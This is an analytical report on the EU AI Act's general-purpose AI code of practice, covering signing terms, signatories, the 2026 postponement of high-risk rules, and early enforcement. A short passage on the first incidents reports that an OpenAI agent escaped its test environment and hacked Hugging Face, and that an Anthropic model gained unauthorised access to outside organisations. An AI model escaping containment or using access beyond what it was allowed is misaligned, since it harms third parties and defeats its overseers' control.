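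MLex's *AI model providers see final draft of EU AI Act’s code* (2025) reports that the Commission planned to publish its assessment of the code together with the first list of signatories, so the companies on that list had to commit before they knew the result. The assessment came on 1 August, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*.

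Signing early probably carried little risk, because the AI Office had overseen the drafting for ten months and was unlikely to reject the result. CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* reports that the Commission's opinion found the code "adequately covers" the duties in Articles 53 and 55. The Commission noted that the code lacked formal key performance indicators, which the drafters had dropped in March, but considered the reporting commitments sufficient for now.

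### The terms of signing

In an FAQ for signatories, the European Commission said providers could sign the code at any time. But it asked existing providers to sign before 1 August, so that the AI Office would know who intended to follow the code when the duties began. The Commission planned to publish the first list of signatories on 1 August, according to its *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). Someone with the authority to bind the company, such as a senior executive, had to sign the form.

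A company that needed the guidelines to know whether the rules covered it had nine working days to read them, compare the code with its own practices and get that signature if it wanted to meet the request. It could also ignore the request. A company that signed in October would get the same legal benefits from then on as one that signed in July, and it would know the result of the adequacy assessment. The pressure to decide by 1 August was mostly political, because the first list would show the public and competitors which companies were missing.

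A provider can also sign only part of the code. Kroet had reported on 10 July that this was still unclear, but the FAQ settled it. The code has separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A signatory that opts out of one loses the benefit of the code for that subject and has to show another way that it meets the duties that chapter covers. This made the decision easier for a company that objected to, say, the copyright measures but already had a safety framework much like the code's.

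Signatories can withdraw at any time. The AI Office has to review the code at least every two years, and when the text changes it will invite signatories to sign the new version. Signing in July 2025 therefore did not commit a company to later versions of the code.

These generous terms weaken the argument that companies needed months to decide. Signing was easy to reverse, though withdrawing could be embarrassing. The better reason for wanting more time was that changing how a company tests its models, secures its servers and handles copyright complaints takes much longer than three weeks.

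### What a company faced if it did not sign

Under the guidelines, a provider that does not sign the code must report its measures to the AI Office and show why they are sufficient. The Commission suggested a gap analysis comparing the provider's measures with those in the code. A company that rejected the code might therefore still have to review each of its measures.

The Commission warned that non-signatories "may also be subject to a larger number of requests for information" and for access to their models, because the AI Office would know less about how they were complying. The law firm Bristows found this part of the guidelines "somewhat ominous", or close to it, and concluded in *EU AI Act - General Purpose AI Code of Practice compliance tools published* (2025) that not signing "may be more trouble than it's worth".

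A small provider without a compliance department would probably find it easier to fill in the code's ready-made form for documenting a model than to design its own documentation and defend it to a regulator. Bristows noted that the suggested length for an answer on the form never exceeds 400 words. A large developer could afford to do either.

The warning was weaker at first than it looked, because until August 2026 the AI Office could ask a non-signatory for documents or access but could not fine it for refusing.

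Signing the code could help a provider in later enforcement. The Commission said it would focus on checking whether signatories kept to the code, and that it "may" treat their commitments as a mitigating factor when setting a fine, but it did not offer them immunity. King & Spalding overstated the benefit when it wrote that signatories enjoy a "rebuttable presumption of conformity", which only harmonised standards provide.

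### Two versions of the same promise

The code contains measures that a company could not put in place in three weeks. In its FAQ for signatories, the Commission cited the cybersecurity measures for models with systemic risk as an example. It promised some patience with signatories that needed more time, but its wording varied from page to page.

The most generous promise of leniency is in the European Commission's questions and answers on the final code. If signatories do not implement everything immediately, the AI Office "will not consider them to have broken their commitments" and "will not reproach them for violating the AI Act". It will assume that they are acting in good faith and help them to comply fully. The Commission's FAQ on the guidelines repeats the promise about commitments but omits the one about violating the Act.

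According to the FAQ for signatories, the AI Office "will not necessarily" consider them to have broken their commitments. The word "necessarily" lets the AI Office judge each case. Suppose a signatory has completed its documentation by December 2025 but has done nothing about security. If the wording were simply "will not", the company could expect the AI Office to treat it as in good standing. With "necessarily" added, the AI Office could ask what the company had been doing since August and decide that it had not made a serious attempt.

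Neither version specifies how much a signatory had to do at the start, or sets a deadline before August 2026 for finishing. The Commission may not have intended a difference, since the two passages are otherwise very similar. But a company deciding whether to sign would have been wise to plan around the softer wording, which is on the page about signing.

The guidelines contain no such promise to signatories. In them, the Commission recognised that providers releasing new models might need time to adapt, and asked those expecting difficulties, whether or not they had signed the code, to tell the AI Office "how and when" they would comply. It also acknowledged that there were still few established outside experts to evaluate models and that their methods might be inconsistent, and planned to take this into account in enforcement. This was a partial concession to CCIA Europe, which had complained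 about the code's measures on external evaluation.

### How far this was a grace period

Lawyers disagreed about whether to call the arrangement a grace period. King & Spalding wrote that the duties would start with "no grace period or pause", but later in the same article that signatories "effectively have until August 2026" to bring new models into full compliance. Bristows called the arrangement "what amounts to an informal grace period".

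Whether the term fits depends on what a provider hoped to avoid. The duties still applied, so a customer building a product on a new model was entitled to its documentation from the day of release.

Signatories also did not need the AI Office's promise of leniency to avoid a fine in the first year, because the Office had no power to fine either signatories or non-signatories during that time.

The months before August 2026 could still have affected a later fine, because fines depend partly on how long a breach lasted. The Commission wrote in its guidelines that from 2 August 2026 it would use fines against providers "who are not fully compliant on that date", which suggests it mainly cared whether a company had complied by then. But it also promised to consider all the factors in Article 101, so a company still in breach that August might have had its earlier months counted against it. Only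 a signatory could have pointed to the AI Office's promise in its defence.

The wording about good faith gave signatories a modest legal advantage. The practical advantage was probably larger, at least for a company planning several releases, because the regulator offered to work closely with signatories during the year so that they could release models in the EU without delay.

Bertuzzi described the arrangement as "an implicit bargain", in which companies received leniency in exchange for signing early. He thought it might have helped win over some of the largest developers.

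For part of July, though, companies could learn about the leniency only through leaks and private meetings. On the day the code came out, Kroet could cite only an unnamed source, who said signatories would not have to comply fully by 2 August.

### One provider with two models

Suppose an American company sells access to its text models in the EU and does not publish their parameters. In June 2025 it released a model trained with 4 × 10^24 operations. It is preparing another, from a new training run of 3 × 10^25 operations, for release on 15 September.

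Both models are well above the threshold of 10^23, so both are general-purpose. Only the September model passes 10^25, so the Act presumes that it poses systemic risk.

| Date | June model | September model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | No duties to meet yet | The GPAI rules begin to apply |
| 16 August 2025 | Nothing due | Last day to notify the Commission |
| 15 September 2025 | Nothing due | The company must meet all its duties under Articles 53 and 55 |
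| 2 August 2026 | Nothing due | The Commission can investigate and fine |
| 2 August 2027 | The company must meet its duties under Article 53 | No change |

The company has little to do for the June model in the summer of 2025. It has until August 2027 to prepare the documentation, apply a copyright policy and publish the training-data summary. It does not have to retrain the model to undo past actions if that is impossible or disproportionately burdensome, but it must disclose and justify any such case.

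The first deadline for the September model comes a month before its release. The Commission expected notice within two weeks of 2 August from providers that were training, or even planning, a model with systemic risk. The company has to report the estimated computing power to two significant figures, here "3.0 × 10^25", and explain how it calculated the figure.

If the company generated 100 examples of synthetic training data with another model and kept the best ten, that number must include the computing power used for all 100, unless the data are publicly accessible. The company can leave out safety testing and failed experiments. The Commission accepts a 30% margin of error, which makes little difference at 3 × 10^25 but matters near the threshold of 10^25. A company that estimates 8 × 10^24 could be within that margin and still have a model above the threshold, so the Commission expects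 providers below the threshold to keep monitoring their use of computing power.

The company may argue in its notification that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, for instance because its benchmark results fall well short of those of the most advanced models. It cannot cite its safeguards, because the Commission treats these as ways of managing a risk that still exists. Making the argument does not suspend the company's duties. The Commission has been able to rule on such arguments since 2 August 2025, a year before it could impose fines.

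The company is based outside the EU, so it must also have an authorised representative there by 15 September. If anything that Articles 53 and 55 require is missing on that day, it is in breach, although it can't be fined for another ten and a half months.

Signing the code changes none of these dates. It changes how the company shows that it has complied with the rules for the September model:

- If it signs all three chapters, it follows the code's measures. These include preparing a model report on systemic risks before release, as the law firm Jones Day explains in *EU AI Act* (2025). It sends the report and its general safety framework to the AI Office. If its security measures are unfinished, it can expect the AI Office to assume good faith.
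- If it signs only the safety chapter, it gets those benefits for its duties under Article 55. It has to demonstrate in its own way that its documentation and copyright policy are adequate.
- If it does not sign, it sends the AI Office a report on how it intends to comply, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. It can choose its own methods, but should expect more questions about them.

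The company has never released a model with systemic risk. The Commission promised to give "particular consideration" to providers in that position, whether or not they signed the code, so that they could launch on time.

The release date matters much more than whether the company signs the code. If it had launched its new model on 1 August instead of 15 September, it would have had until August 2027 to comply. The Act therefore gave developers a reason to rush out nearly finished models in July, even though it was meant to make them test their most powerful models carefully.

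The Commission's definition of a model has a similar effect, because it treats everything a provider does to a model after the main training run, including fine-tuning, as part of the same model's life. If the company had trained its June model further, the improved model would have kept the 2027 date. The company started a new training run instead, so its duties for the new model begin on the day of release.

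## Which companies signed the code, and when

By 1 August 2025, the day before the GPAI duties began, 26 companies had signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. No large developer publicly cited a lack of time as a reason for its decision.

| Company | Date | Answer | Reasons or reservations |
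|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | By 11 July | Will sign | None reported |
| OpenAI | 11 July | Will sign if the AI Board approves the code | Close to its existing safety work |
| Meta | 18 July | Refuses | Legal uncertainty, measures beyond the Act |
| Anthropic | 21 July | Will sign | Supports transparency and safety rules |
| Google | 30 July | Will sign | Worried about copyright, slow approvals and trade secrets |
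| Microsoft | 31 July | Signs | Trust in its models, but wants a simpler Act |
| xAI | 31 July | Will sign the safety chapter only | Objects to the other parts |
| Amazon | 1 August | On the first list | None reported |

Most of these dates are for public announcements. Companies emailed their signed forms to the AI Office, and the Commission's list does not include the dates of individual signatures.

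### The trade associations' reaction

On 10 July, Google and OpenAI told journalists they were reviewing the text, according to a press extract in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU code of practice presenting AI Act enforcement details unveiled*. Microsoft declined to comment, and Amazon and Mistral did not reply.

CCIA Europe was quicker, complaining in a statement that day of "months of major delays and missed deadlines" and calling the code a "disproportionate burden" on AI providers. It objected mostly to the code's content, but it also said that "with so little time left" companies were "left in the dark", as Andrews reported. The Information Technology Industry Council, another trade association, was more neutral. Its policy director, Marco Leto Barone, said companies would have to decide whether the code was workable, and wanted the Commission's guidelines to give them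 enough time to comply.

CCIA Europe had warned that signatories would be at a disadvantage to companies that stayed out, but its members Amazon and Google signed. Meta, also a member, did not sign, and neither did Apple, which is missing from every version of the list discussed below.

### Mistral's two positions

Mistral was the first leading developer to agree to sign the code, and OpenAI was the second, on 11 July, according to MLex's *OpenAI commits to EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Eight days before OpenAI's announcement, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, had signed the letter asking for a two-year pause.

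Mistral's two positions are compatible, because the EU AI Champions Initiative's letter was about when the legal duties should start and the code is about how to meet them. On 4 July the Commission had refused a pause, so Mistral had to plan for the August date regardless of its preference. Mensch and the letter's other signatories had also not criticised the code's content. They complained that it "has yet to be released", and it was released a week later.

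Mistral agreed to sign within about a day of the code's publication, which weakens the argument that companies needed two more years to prepare. But it may have seen the final draft earlier, as members of the European Parliament said most providers had. Agreeing to sign is also much easier than carrying out every measure, and Mensch may have been thinking mainly of the high-risk rules, which affect Mistral's customers. Mistral's reasons for signing remain partly a guess because they are less well documented than those of its American competitors.

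Black Forest Labs did the same, but took longer. Its co-founder Robin Rombach signed the clock-stop letter, and the company joined the code sometime between August 2025 and April 2026. No other company that signed the letter appears on the Commission's lists.

### The American companies that signed in full

OpenAI committed to signing the code six days before the European Commission announced on 17 July that the AI Office was formally inviting signatures, and a week before the guidelines came out. Its commitment was conditional on the AI Board approving the current version of the code. OpenAI's announcement, *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe*, presented the code as an extension of the company's existing practices, such as publishing a safety framework and reports on the risks of its major models. Much of the announcement promoted other plans, including European data centres.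 OpenAI later described itself as the first US company to sign.

Anthropic announced on 21 July that it intended to sign, according to CADE Project's *Anthropic to sign EU’s General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). It wrote that the code's safety frameworks build on its own Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages the risks of more capable models. It cautioned that the rules should stay flexible because the industry was still working out how to assess systemic risks.

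Microsoft took longer. On 18 July its president, Brad Smith, said, "I think it's likely we will sign. We need to read the documents" (Reuters, *Microsoft likely to sign EU AI code of practice*, 2025). His answer was reasonable, since the code had been public for eight days and the Commission announced the guidelines that same day. It is also the clearest public sign that a large developer needed more time to decide.

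Microsoft confirmed its signature on 31 July. Nanna-Louise Linde, its head of European government affairs, said the company wanted to build trust in its models and show that it complied with EU law, but thought the AI Act "would benefit from simplification" (CIO Dive, 2025).

Google had announced the day before that it would sign. Its *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* said the final version came closer to supporting Europe's economic goals than the early drafts. Google still worried about departures from EU copyright law, requirements that might expose trade secrets, and "steps that slow approvals". The last concern is about how quickly Google could release models in Europe and has little to do with how long it had to prepare for August. Google still signed without opting out of anything, according to MLex's *Google signs EU's code of practice for AI models* (2025).

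### Meta's refusal and xAI's partial signature

Joel Kaplan announced on 18 July that Meta would not sign the code (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). In a LinkedIn post, reproduced by the law firm UGGC Avocats, he objected that the code created legal uncertainties for model developers and that some measures "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He said this over-reach would hold back both the most advanced models in Europe and the European companies that wanted to build on them.

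Kaplan cited the clock-stop letter as support, but it was weak evidence. The business leaders who signed it had complained about unclear and overlapping EU rules in general and asked for more time. They could not have been objecting to the final code, which the Commission had not yet published.

Meta had also decided against the drafts long before July. On 4 February, Kaplan called the code "unworkable and infeasible" and said it created "unnecessary hurdles" for Western open-source models, according to Agence Europe's *Meta says future European AI Code of Practice is infeasible* (2025). The experts published two more versions after that, but neither won Meta over. Meta refused to sign even though the Commission had already confirmed that companies could sign only some chapters, as MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice* (2025) points out.

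xAI used that option on 31 July. It said that it "supports AI safety" and would sign the safety and security chapter, according to The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*. But it called other requirements in the Act and the code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach", as quoted in The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

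### How the list has changed

Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported the first list of signatories on 1 August. A copy of the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) from 4 August lists their names. Besides the companies already mentioned, they include IBM, Canada's Cohere, Germany's Aleph Alpha and much smaller firms. The Commission warned that some signatories might not appear on the list immediately.

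| Version of the list | Companies signing in full | Changes since the previous version |
|---|---|---|
| 4 August 2025 | 26 | First list |
| April 2026 | 28 | Added Black Forest Labs, LINAGORA and re-inventa; dropped Re-AuditIA |
| September 2026 | 21 | Added AI Studio Delta; dropped eight smaller names |

xAI appears separately in all three versions, still with only the safety chapter.

The April 2026 version of the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* may overstate the number of newcomers, since re-inventa could be Re-AuditIA under a new name. By September, re-inventa had also gone from the list, along with Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise and Virtuo Turing. None of the large developers has left. The Commission did not explain on the page why the eight names had gone. Some companies may have withdrawn,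 or the AI Office may have removed firms that turned out not to provide GPAI models.

Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not on any of the three lists, and their reasons are unclear. The code may offer them less because all three have released models openly, and the Act exempts many open-source models from the documentation duties. That cannot fully explain their absence, because Mistral also releases open models and signed at once.

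### Whether the short window changed the result

Counting xAI, 27 companies signed at least part of the code before 2 August 2025. About nine in ten of the known signatories therefore joined in the 23 days before that date, since the later lists add only three or four companies, depending on whether re-inventa was new. A company that joined and left between two versions of the list would not appear in either.

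Companies that wanted to sign but ran out of time in July could still have signed in September or the following spring. If there had been many of them, the list of signatories should have grown more than it did. This is decent evidence that the short window did not keep many companies out for good, though it is not conclusive, because a company that joined in May 2026 would have had only a few months of the AI Office's promised leniency left.

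The evidence is much stronger for Meta and xAI, because both objected to the code's content and neither had changed its position more than a year later. The guidelines were not published until the day Meta refused to sign, which might partly explain its complaint about "legal uncertainties", but Meta still has not signed.

The other companies may have been concerned about time even though they did not mention it. Google had asked about grace periods in June but did not mention this in its July announcement. By then the Commission had confirmed that it would be lenient with signatories, so Google may have felt that it had got what it needed.

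The rush may have increased the number of early signatures. Euronews wrote that existing providers "needed" to sign before 1 August, so some companies may have mistaken a request from the Commission for a deadline. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. "Forcing" is too strong a word, because Meta could refuse outright and xAI could reject two of the three chapters, but the Commission did offer signatories easier treatment.

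The delay before publication may have mattered more than the lack of time after it. Brando Benifei, the Parliament's lead negotiator on the Act, told Andrews that model providers "obtained important concessions" in the final code. If they won some of those concessions between May and July, fewer large developers could have signed a code published on time, even with 92 days to consider it. Google's remark that the text had improved is consistent with this, though Google did not say which changes persuaded it or when the experts made them.

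The evidence is not enough to tell whether the short window held up smaller developers. No public register lists every GPAI provider, so nobody can calculate what share signed, and a start-up that ran out of time in July 2025 would probably not have announced it. Black Forest Labs is the most plausible example of a company that was held up, since Rombach had asked for more time and the company then signed late, but it could just as easily have been in no hurry.

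## What was postponed and what was enforced after August 2025

The signatories of the clock-stop letter had asked for two more years for high-risk AI systems and for GPAI models. Providers of high-risk systems eventually got an extra 12 or 16 months. GPAI providers got no postponement, and in August 2026 the Commission began to use its new powers over them.

| Rules | Original date | Date the letter sought | Date after the 2026 amendment |
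|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems in sensitive areas | 2 August 2026 | August 2028 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | Unclear | 2 August 2028 |
| GPAI duties, new models | 2 August 2025 | August 2027 | Unchanged |
| Fines for GPAI providers | 2 August 2026 | Not mentioned | Unchanged |

### From "no overall moratorium" to a proposal

In September 2025 the Commission still had not decided what to do about the high-risk rules. That month Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister who had written an influential report on EU competitiveness, said the Commission should consider pausing the Act because of unknown risks. On 22 September Yvo Volman, a Commission director, told a European Parliament committee that there was "not going to be an overall moratorium", according to Euronews' *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act* (2025). He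 added that the coming digital omnibus would not completely overhaul the Act either.

The word "overall" allowed for a partial pause, though the headline suggests that the Commission had refused any pause. The Commission proposed a partial pause two months later.

Denmark, which had chaired the Council since July, wanted a partial pause. On 10 October its digital minister, Caroline Stage Olsen, defended the idea, arguing that the standards for high-risk systems were late. If companies can't comply, she asked, "what's the point?", adding, "It's our fault if we're not ready". Stieffatre, in *Danish Presidency of Council of EU still pushing for regulatory pause*, listed Czechia, Lithuania, Finland and Portugal as also supporting a pause, but saw little sign that the Commission wanted to reopen the issue.

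The Center for Democracy and Technology Europe (CDT Europe), a digital rights group, discussed a pause with governments, regulators and campaigners on the day Volman spoke. Some governments wanted to suspend the high-risk duties if the pause was "limited and targeted". CDT Europe warned of a "vicious circle" in which talk of a pause led member states to delay appointing the national authorities that would supervise the rules.

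### A moving date, then a fixed one

The European Commission published its proposal, the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, on 19 November 2025. It tied the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of guidance, rather than simply adding a year as many people had expected. The law firm CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* explains that once the Commission confirmed that standards or other guidance were available, the rules would have started six months later for systems in sensitive areas and twelve months later for AI in regulated products. If the guidance never came, they would still have started on 2 December 2027 for the first group and 2 August 2028 for the second.

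If the Commission had confirmed in January 2027 that the standards for recruitment software were ready, the rules would have applied from July 2027, five months before the final date. This arrangement was a reasonable answer to the problem Poland's Dariusz Standerski had described in June 2025, since companies would have had time to use the standards, and slow work on the standards could not have delayed the rules forever. But a company could not have known its deadline until about six months beforehand.

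The Parliament and the Council replaced the moving date with what the EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a Council statement, calls "a fixed timeline". They chose the two dates that the Commission had proposed as the latest possible start dates. Companies therefore know when the rules start, but the delay is the longest the Commission proposed, even if the standards arrive early.

Legislators had hoped to agree in late April 2026, but disagreed about AI in regulated products, according to Mondaq's *Digital omnibus on AI*. They reached a deal on 7 May. After the final votes in June, the law entered into force on 27 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital omnibus on AI regulation*. It had taken 250 days from proposal to entry into force, five times as long as the sustainability directive, and the high-risk rules were due to start six days later.

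For most of that time, a company selling recruitment software had to either prepare for August 2026 or assume that the date would move. That assumption was fairly safe by May but not in January, when a careful company may have paid for work that it could have put off until 2027.

### The reasons for the delay

The recitals of the final law, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), explain the delay. Standards and guidance for high-risk systems were late, and so were the national authorities. Keeping the August 2026 date would have put the "effective entry into application" of the rules at risk and could have raised companies' costs significantly.

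Germany and Sweden had given the first reason in June 2025, and it is a good one. The second is more awkward, because governments were responsible for appointing the authorities. Some of the governments that voted for the delay had helped to cause it, much as CDT Europe had warned. Even so, the delay made practical sense, because a company could not have obtained a decision from an authority that did not exist.

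In the recitals, legislators also told the Commission to have its supporting documents ready "in due time", to avoid further delays. Recitals are not binding, but some articles set deadlines. The Commission must publish guidelines on AI in regulated products by 1 August 2027, a year before those rules apply. Its guidance on how providers should monitor high-risk systems after selling them is due by 2 September 2027, 91 days before the rules for sensitive areas begin. Legislators had left 92 days between the deadline for the GPAI code and the start of the GPAI duties, so a delay like the one in 2025 would again use up most of the time available.

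The Commission has started earlier on at least one document. Some users of high-risk systems must assess effects on fundamental rights from December 2027, and the Commission published a draft template for these assessments in November 2026 (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It is taking comments until 15 January 2027.

### Objections to the new law

Critics disagreed about whether legislators had changed too much or too little. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argued that they had changed too little. She called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and wrote that the EU had only given itself more time. In her view, the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, and delaying them does not change that. CCIA Europe had made a similar complaint, calling the delay the bare minimum.

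Legislators changed the substance of the Act. They narrowed the definition of a safety component, which is part of the test for whether AI in a product counts as high-risk. They moved AI in machinery largely out of the Act and into the EU's machinery law. They also replaced the duty to ensure that staff understand AI with a duty to support their learning, which does not require guaranteeing any level of knowledge.

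These are the kind of "targeted changes" that the signatories of the EDRi letter had feared in July 2025, and legislators made them in the same law as the delay. But from 2 December 2026, that law also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The signatories also got the advisory forum they had asked for, which held its second meeting in November 2026.

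The delay also lets more systems avoid the high-risk rules, which generally do not cover systems already on the market before the start date unless their design later changes significantly. For example, a company that first sells an exam-scoring tool in September 2027 can keep selling the same version after December 2027 without meeting the high-risk requirements. Under the old calendar, the tool would have had to comply from its first day. If the tool is intended for use by public authorities, the company has until August 2030 to comply.

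Moving the date by 16 months therefore exempted new systems released in that period, some of them permanently. How much this matters depends on how often companies redesign their products. Software changes quickly, but not every update will be significant enough to end the exemption.

### The GPAI dates in the amended text

The same law did not change the GPAI dates. It amended Article 113 of the AI Act, which sets the start dates, by replacing point (a) on prohibited practices and point (c) on high-risk systems. It did not amend point (b), under which the GPAI duties apply from 2 August 2025, or the general date of 2 August 2026, when the Commission's enforcement powers began. It also left unchanged Article 101 on fines and the August 2027 deadline for models already on the market in August 2025.

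The reasons for delaying the high-risk rules would not have applied to general-purpose AI models. By the time the Commission proposed the delay, providers of these models had the code, the guidelines and the template, and the Commission had found the code adequate. Delays in appointing national authorities did not matter either, because the Commission supervises these models itself.

Legislators did adjust some of the rules around GPAI models:

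- The Commission can no longer give a code "general validity" through an implementing act. The recitals explain that codes have limited legal effect, so formal approval is not strictly necessary. Providers can still rely on a code that the Commission has found adequate, and the Commission kept its power to write common rules if a code is inadequate.
- The AI Office becomes the only supervisor of most AI systems that a company builds on its own GPAI model, or on one from the same corporate group. If a developer offers a chatbot based on its own model, it now usually deals with one regulator for both.
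- The AI Office must get "adequate resources" for enforcement. Legislators set no number, and made the promise subject to the EU's normal budget process.

### A cooperative year, then formal questions

The first year of the GPAI duties was as gentle as the Commission had promised. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm acts as the EU representative of GPAI providers, calls the AI Office's approach in that period "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The code's signatories also had a taskforce from January 2026.

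The Commission's powers took effect on 2 August 2026. It can now fine a company just for refusing to answer a request for information (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Stan's headline and Mätzler's article both call the date the end of a "grace period", a term Thomas Regnier had rejected in July 2025.

On 24 August, 22 days later, the AI Office sent its first formal requests to providers. According to Mätzler, they were titled "Simple request for information", though their contents were more complex. The AI Office expected companies to have checked whether their models were general-purpose or posed systemic risk, prepared their documentation and appointed a representative. It also expected them to have signed the code or found another way to cover its three chapters. It asked providers of models with systemic risk further questions about their duties under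 Article 55.

Virkkunen confirmed that week that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, but she did not name the companies, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. On 1 September the Commission said it had written to more than 30 providers, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a post on the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web. The post says one group of requests dealt with the safety of the most advanced models and another with copyright and transparency. The latter was aimed particularly at companies that had stayed out of the voluntary talks or had not published a summary of their training data.

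If that count is right, some recipients had probably not signed the code, because the longest published list of signatories has only 29 companies, including xAI. This fits the Commission's warning in 2025 that companies outside the code might get more questions.

The AI Office also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other firms' models. It appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, belatedly filling a gap left when it could not find a lead scientist in 2025.

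### The first incidents

Two security incidents in the summer of 2026 gave the AI Office an early test. An OpenAI agent escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

At a press briefing on 11 September, Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and mentioned the power to withdraw or recall models in extreme cases, according to KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). He also said the AI Act was "fully enforced", which was true of the Commission's powers over GPAI models but not of the high-risk rules, which had just been postponed to 2027 and 2028.

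The AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. Virkkunen disclosed these requests in October, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. The Commission followed up in November, according to Uuk, asking both companies how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what they had changed since.

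Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. It generally exempts testing before a model's release, and the OpenAI agent broke out of a test. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, cites a New York Times report that called this a murky area for enforcement. Starting the GPAI duties later would not have affected this question, which depends on what the rules cover.

### Criticism of the pace and the staffing

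Axel Voss, who had warned during the negotiations that the Act's deadlines were too short, complained in autumn 2026 that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted and that the Commission's working methods did not suit such a fast-moving technology. The two complaints are compatible, since a regulator with an unrealistic timetable may well be unprepared when its powers begin.

In November, The Future Society and two other organisations, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, asked EU leaders to ensure the rules were fully enforced. They wanted the Commission to follow its questions with model evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. They also argued that the strictest duties depend too much on what providers declare about themselves, so the EU should be able to check claims about computing power and test results.

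The Commission often takes years over competition cases, so three months of questions is not slow by its standards, and the first requests came quickly. But AI companies release new models every few months, so an investigation at the Commission's usual pace could end after the model in question has left the market.

Staffing is a more serious problem. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began. In September, the New York Times put the office's AI safety unit at about 40. Both figures probably refer to the same unit, and the whole AI Office is larger. Even so, 36 people is little more than one for each provider that received a request in August, and the 2026 law gave the office more systems to supervise. Eight think tanks asked for 160 staff by 2030, according to *EU AI Act má 36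 úředníků* (AI Founders, 2026).

### The predictions of 2025

The business groups were right that the standards for high-risk systems would not be ready in time. Legislators accepted this argument and delayed the rules for systems in sensitive areas by two-thirds of the time the clock-stop signatories had wanted.

The founders' warnings about GPAI models have held up less well. They had written that companies could not comply with rules that did not yet exist in workable form. By August 2026, the AI Office was asking about documents that providers had had a year to prepare. Some providers apparently still had no public training-data summary. Missing guidance no longer explained this, because the template had been available since July 2025, but some of these providers may have been relying on the later deadline for older models.

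CCIA Europe had predicted that signing the code would put companies at a disadvantage. The first requests are some evidence against this, since the questions on copyright and transparency were aimed particularly at companies that had not engaged with the AI Office. But signing did not spare companies from scrutiny. The Commission has publicly pressed OpenAI and Anthropic, which both signed the whole code, harder than any other provider, and their incidents are the obvious reason.

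Hugo Weber of Mirakl had feared that American developers would keep their newest models out of Europe. According to KIberblick, the Commission declined in September 2026 to say which versions of the OpenAI and Anthropic models were available in the EU, so its answer does not show whether this happened. The founders' prediction that start-ups would leave and investors would stay away is even harder to test, because that would require a comparison with a Europe that had paused the rules, and neither side has a convincing way to make one.

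### The labelling code of 2026

The EU soon had another chance to publish a code in good time, this one on AI-generated content. Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output in a way that software can detect. Companies that use such systems must label deepfakes and some AI-written texts on matters of public interest. According to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content*, these duties applied from 2 August 2026, and the Commission published a voluntary code explaining them that June.

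The Commission's page gives only the month, so companies had between 33 and 62 days. That is more than GPAI providers had in 2025, but far fewer than the 92 days legislators had planned for those providers.

| | GPAI code | Labelling code |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 10 July 2025 | June 2026 |
| Duties began | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2026 |
| Days in between | 23 | 33 to 62 |
| Extra time for products already on the market | Two years | Four months |

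The Commission evidently expected the same complaint as in 2025, because its FAQ includes a question about complying when the code comes out "only shortly ahead of August 2026". The Commission gave much the same answer as before, that a late code does not change the date in the law.

The terms of signing improved in 2026. OpenAI had to make its own commitment conditional on approval of the code in 2025, whereas the 2026 form made every signature conditional on a positive assessment. Companies had to return the form by 27 July to be on the first public list.

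The Digital Omnibus gave providers whose generative systems were on the market before 2 August 2026 until 2 December to start marking their output, at least five months after the code's publication. Providers of existing GPAI models also got extra time by law, but they had two years rather than four months. A provider launching a new system in August got no extension, and neither did a company that had to label its deepfakes.

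When the code came out, even the providers that qualified for extra time could not be sure of getting it. The Commission's FAQ still described it as applying "if adopted". The law granting it entered into force on 27 July, the day the signature forms were due.
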